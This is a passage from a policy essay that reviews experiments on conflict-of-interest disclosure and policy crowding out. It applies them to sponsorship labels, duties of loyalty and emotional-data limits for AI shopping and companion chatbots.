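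*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two explanations. One is moral licensing, which also appeared in the survey about jelly beans. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the client to discount it. A second set of experiments, in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), repeated the result with a more realistic task. Estimators guessed the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh with help from advisers who had seen the prices of similar houses nearby. The estimators again earned less when they knew about the advisers' conflict of interest.

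In a follow-up study, most advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they thought an obvious exaggeration would make the client suspicious. Disclosure could therefore improve advice in a market where clients are good at spotting exaggeration.

The experiments on chatbots and sponsorship labels could not have detected any of this, because the researchers wrote the chatbots' instructions and gave the same ones to labelled and unlabelled chatbots. A real operator could write more aggressive instructions once a label was in place. To test this, researchers could pay volunteers a commission to write instructions for a sales assistant, tell half of them that shoppers would see a sponsorship label, and compare the results. If the volunteers who expected a label wrote more aggressive instructions, the existing experiments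 would overstate how much labels help shoppers.

### Clients who feel pressed to comply

Clients may follow advice they distrust because refusing it is awkward. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments on this. In one version of the task, people chose between two dice with different prizes. Die A's prizes were worth more than twice as much on average as die B's, and about 92% of people without an adviser preferred A. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the person they advised chose B.

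When these advisers recommended B, 52% of people who didn't know about the conflict of interest took the advice, compared with 81% of those who did. The people who knew trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but felt more pressure to help the adviser. Sah and her colleagues think that people were reluctant to seem unhelpful, and that refusing can feel like accusing the adviser of corruption.

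The pressure fell considerably when someone else told the client about the conflict without the adviser knowing. It also fell when clients could choose in private or had time to think first.

Most people probably worry less about insulting an AI shopping assistant than about insulting someone in person. A disclosure seems more likely to create pressure to buy when it comes from a companion chatbot that the user thinks of as a friend. If the companion says, "I earn a little when you buy through me," a lonely user might buy something to please it. No published experiment appears to have tested this. Until one does, it would be safer to put the notice in the app's own window instead of the companion's messages, and to let the user complete the purchase after the conversation has ended.

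### When disclosure improved advice

Disclosure seemed to work better in some later experiments. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah cite research by Bryan Church and Xi Kuang suggesting that it works better when clients can punish a biased adviser, and another study in which many rounds of feedback seemed to teach people how to respond to a disclosure. The advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not refuse their conflict of interest. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein reported that when advisers could refuse one, having to disclose it led more of them to do so.

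Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the positive results carry over to everyday life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A patient can rarely tell whether her doctor's recommendation is biased, and even the doctor may not know.

The evidence from medical practice is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes research on American laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. Drug companies mostly promote branded products, so the fall in generic prescriptions suggests that doctors became more cautious overall, which may or may not have been good for patients. A 2012 federal law hardly changed the average payment,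 but companies began paying more money to fewer doctors. In states that published payments, the amounts later fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

One possible reason is that people will give up a free lunch, but not a large consulting fee, to avoid the embarrassment of appearing on a public list. Sponsorship labels could affect AI companies similarly. An operator might give up a small commission that would make its assistant look biased but keep the deals that bring in most of its revenue.

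Second opinions are another way to make disclosure work. In one of the 2011 experiments, when people heard only from an adviser with a conflict of interest, they took the advice almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. The second opinion had this effect only when both advisers disclosed their position, the conflicted adviser's advice was clearly biased and people received both opinions at once. Human second opinions cost money and take time, whereas a shopper can put the same question to another chatbot in seconds. That would be an advantage for AI users if the second chatbot had no deal with the same brand.

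### Whether a mild measure reduces support for a strong one

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published the best-known test of political crowding out in 2019. They asked Americans whether they would introduce a carbon tax, which economists widely regard as the most effective way to cut emissions. Some participants could also introduce a nudge, a small change to how people make a choice that leaves every option open. This one would sign households up to renewable electricity unless they opted out. Participants who were offered the nudge could choose both policies.

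| Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge as an option | Support for the tax with the nudge as an option |
|---|---|---|
| **201 people** | 70% | 55% |
| **401 people** | 72% | 63% (not significant) |
| **399 people, told that the tax would raise the cost of basics** | 46% | 38% (not significant) |
| **About 400 people, told the same** | 45% | 26% |
| **About 400 people, told the same, with a nudge about pensions instead** | 44% | 44% |

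Support for the tax fell only when the nudge dealt with the same problem, so people were not just reluctant to support two policies at once. In a separate experiment with graduates of a public policy school, 76% supported the carbon tax when they considered it first, and 59% when they considered the nudge first. More than half of the graduates had held a job in which they influenced policy.

People seem to have believed that the nudge would solve much of the problem. In several experiments they rated it at least as effective as the tax, although it would do far less. In the last experiment, 60% supported the tax after considering the nudge, compared with 72% when the researchers also explained how little the nudge would achieve. That explanation did not reduce support for the nudge. A government that introduces AI-source labels could likewise say when announcing them that such labels have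 barely reduced persuasion in experiments.

In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023) found a related effect in two experiments with 1,800 people. Participants who read about measures aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, were more likely to hold individuals responsible for a problem than those who read about taxes and mandates. They were also more likely to donate to a group that educates individuals than to one that campaigns for systemic reform.

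Other researchers have looked for crowding out and not found it. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, ran experiments with 303 people in Iran, 308 Australian students and more than 600 other Australians. Participants rated lists of climate measures that were mostly or entirely about either lifestyle or government action. Which list they rated made no significant difference to how strongly they supported government policies or how much responsibility they gave the government.

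Ghasemi and colleagues had people rate lists of measures, whereas the Americans in the carbon tax experiments decided whether to introduce a tax while an easier option was available, so the study is not a direct replication. The Americans' decision is closer to the one legislators face when bills for a label and a ban arrive in the same session. Ghasemi and colleagues also suggest that Australians and Iranians may be less inclined than Americans to see the two kinds of policy as rivals. The earlier studies they review are also mixed. In one, Japanese participants who completed a checklist of their energy-saving habits became less supportive of a higher carbon tax. In others, people's own environmental efforts did not reduce their support for government action.

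Crowding out therefore seems to occur in some conditions, especially when people overestimate how well the milder measure works, but it is far from inevitable. None of these experiments involved labels on AI. Researchers could test this directly by asking people whether to ban paid steering by chatbots, offering half of them a labelling rule as well, and telling some of that half how little labels have achieved.

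### Labels that came with stronger rules

Chile shows that a label can support stronger rules. According to Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies*, its bans on sales in schools and on advertising to children under 14 apply to foods with a black octagon label. The same limits therefore determined which products got a label and which ones the bans covered. Without the labels, officials would have needed some other definition of unhealthy food. An AI regulator could likewise use one set of tests both to grade shopping assistants and to decide which ones may advertise to children.

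Tobacco warnings have also come with other measures. The WHO's tobacco convention covers taxes, smoke-free places and advertising bans as well as warnings. Even in the United States, a ban on broadcast advertising followed just four years after the first labelling act. The historian Allan Brandt told History.com that the 1965 rules were "very weak" but showed that the political system could regulate a powerful industry.

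These examples show that labels don't always prevent stronger rules. But they can't show how a label affects a reluctant government, because a government that cares a lot about public health may adopt every measure it can.

Public opinion gives legislators a reason to stop at labels. In an American survey on ultra-processed food, reported in PsyPost's *New study reveals which ultra-processed food regulations Americans actually support*, 68.4% of respondents wanted to restrict sales in schools, but only 43.6% supported a tax, the least popular of six policies. Policies that give people information tend to be popular. A legislator who wants to be seen to act could introduce a label and avoid the argument over a tax, even if voters would accept some restrictions.

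The increased support for penalties in the British chatbot experiment is only weak evidence against crowding out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a disclosure of bad conduct but did not offer them a labelling law as a solution. Someone might be angry about a manipulative chatbot and still feel that a law requiring notices had dealt with the problem. An AI-source label did not increase support for penalties, so it is more likely than an intent disclosure to leave people satisfied.

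### Signs that an AI label is displacing protection

The best evidence that a disclosure displaced stronger protection is a stronger rule already in draft, as the Trade Commission's warning was in 1964. Comparing countries can also help. The EU has adopted rules that prohibit companies from calling a product carbon neutral based on carbon offsets, while British guidance recommends disclosing the offsets. Ozdemir Oluk tested such a disclosure on 1,339 British tea drinkers and found no evidence that it changed what they would pay. British consumers may therefore have a disclosure that does little where EU consumers have a ban, though Britain might not have adopted a ban even without the guidance.

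The text of a law that requires AI labels gives the earliest sign of whether the labels will take the place of stronger protection. People who want stronger protection should worry if a clause makes labelled chatbots immune from lawsuits or stops states from regulating them in other ways. They can be reassured by a clause that preserves other laws, such as the provision in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act that leaves other transparency duties in place.

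Labelling an AI system does not exempt it from Article 5 of the AI Act, which since February 2025 has prohibited AI that uses deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. But persuading someone to buy a slightly more expensive pair of shoes would probably not count as significant harm, so the label and general consumer law may be the only protection in ordinary shopping.

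A lack of auditing is another bad sign, especially for disclosures of intent, because an operator could reassure both users and legislators by falsely stating its aims.

Finally, a regulator may count notices instead of measuring their effects. If 99% of shopping assistants carry the required label, the law looks successful even if shoppers choose sponsored products as often as before. The laws on companion reminders have this weakness because none sets a target for reducing dependence. A legislature could reduce the risk by choosing an outcome to measure in advance, such as the share of test shoppers who buy a worse product because an assistant promoted it. It would also schedule a vote on a stronger rule, to be held if the figure hasn't fallen after two years.

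### Stronger rules and what they cost

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah think policymakers should work harder to remove conflicts of interest. The most direct way to do this for a shopping assistant would be to ban operators from taking money to change what the assistant recommends or how it describes products. In the book experiment, removing the sales pitch reduced sponsored choices far more than labelling it did.

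The ban would cost operators a lot of money for the same reason. The neutral chatbot produced about 7 more sponsored choices per 100 readers than if readers had ignored all promotion, and the persuading chatbot produced about 41 more. If advertisers paid for each extra choice, banning the sales pitch would cut the operator's income by more than four-fifths. Real markets will differ, but some operators would probably start charging for assistants that are now free, which would hurt people who can't afford them.

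The ban would also need careful wording to cover retailers that promote their own products. American operators would probably challenge it as a restriction on commercial speech, and the government would have to show that a label could not achieve the same purpose. The experiments on sponsorship labels would help it show this.

A milder rule would allow advertising but keep it apart from the advice. Advertisements would appear in a separate panel, and the system that writes the answers would have no data on who had paid. Regulators similarly made accounting firms separate auditing from consulting after clients' consulting fees had compromised audits. Separation preserves some advertising income, but the operator still benefits from conversations that lead to purchases. It could therefore train its assistant to encourage spending in general without favouring any advertiser.

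A duty of loyalty would be broader. It would require an assistant's operator to put the user's interests ahead of its own, much as a lawyer must for a client. This would cover tactics that nobody has thought of yet, including ones that involve no payment. But companies would not know exactly what the duty required until courts had decided some cases, and cautious ones might remove useful features in the meantime. The duty also suits advisers better than openly partisan speakers, such as a campaign's chatbot, which nobody expects to be loyal to the voter.

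Disclosure could also weaken a duty of loyalty. American investment advisers owe their clients this duty, but they can often satisfy it by fully disclosing a conflict and getting the client's informed consent. If AI law copied that arrangement, an operator could keep a conflict of interest by asking users to click "I agree". Legislators who want the duty to protect people should specify which conflicts are prohibited even with consent.

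Limits on emotional data would deal with a chatbot that detects a user's loneliness and uses it to sell her something. The AI Act already bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but only where it relies on biometric data. Banning particular uses, such as timing a sales offer to a user's low mood or using her attachment to keep her from leaving, would be better than banning all inference of emotions from text, because a chatbot has to recognise despair to respond properly to a suicidal user. Enforcement would be difficult, since the same model that comforts the user also writes the offer, and its operator could say that any link between the two was accidental.

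Outside testers could look for such links by playing the same customer in a good mood and in a bad one, and checking whether the assistant pushes harder in the second case. If they needed about 300 conversations to catch a rare tactic with one type of user, testing 20 types would take 6,000 conversations for each version of the assistant. Software could play most of the users at modest cost, but people would still have to judge the doubtful cases. Operators would also have to give testers access without learning who the testers were. Small companies might struggle to pay for this, so a regulator could test the most widely used assistants first and fund the work with a levy on their operators.
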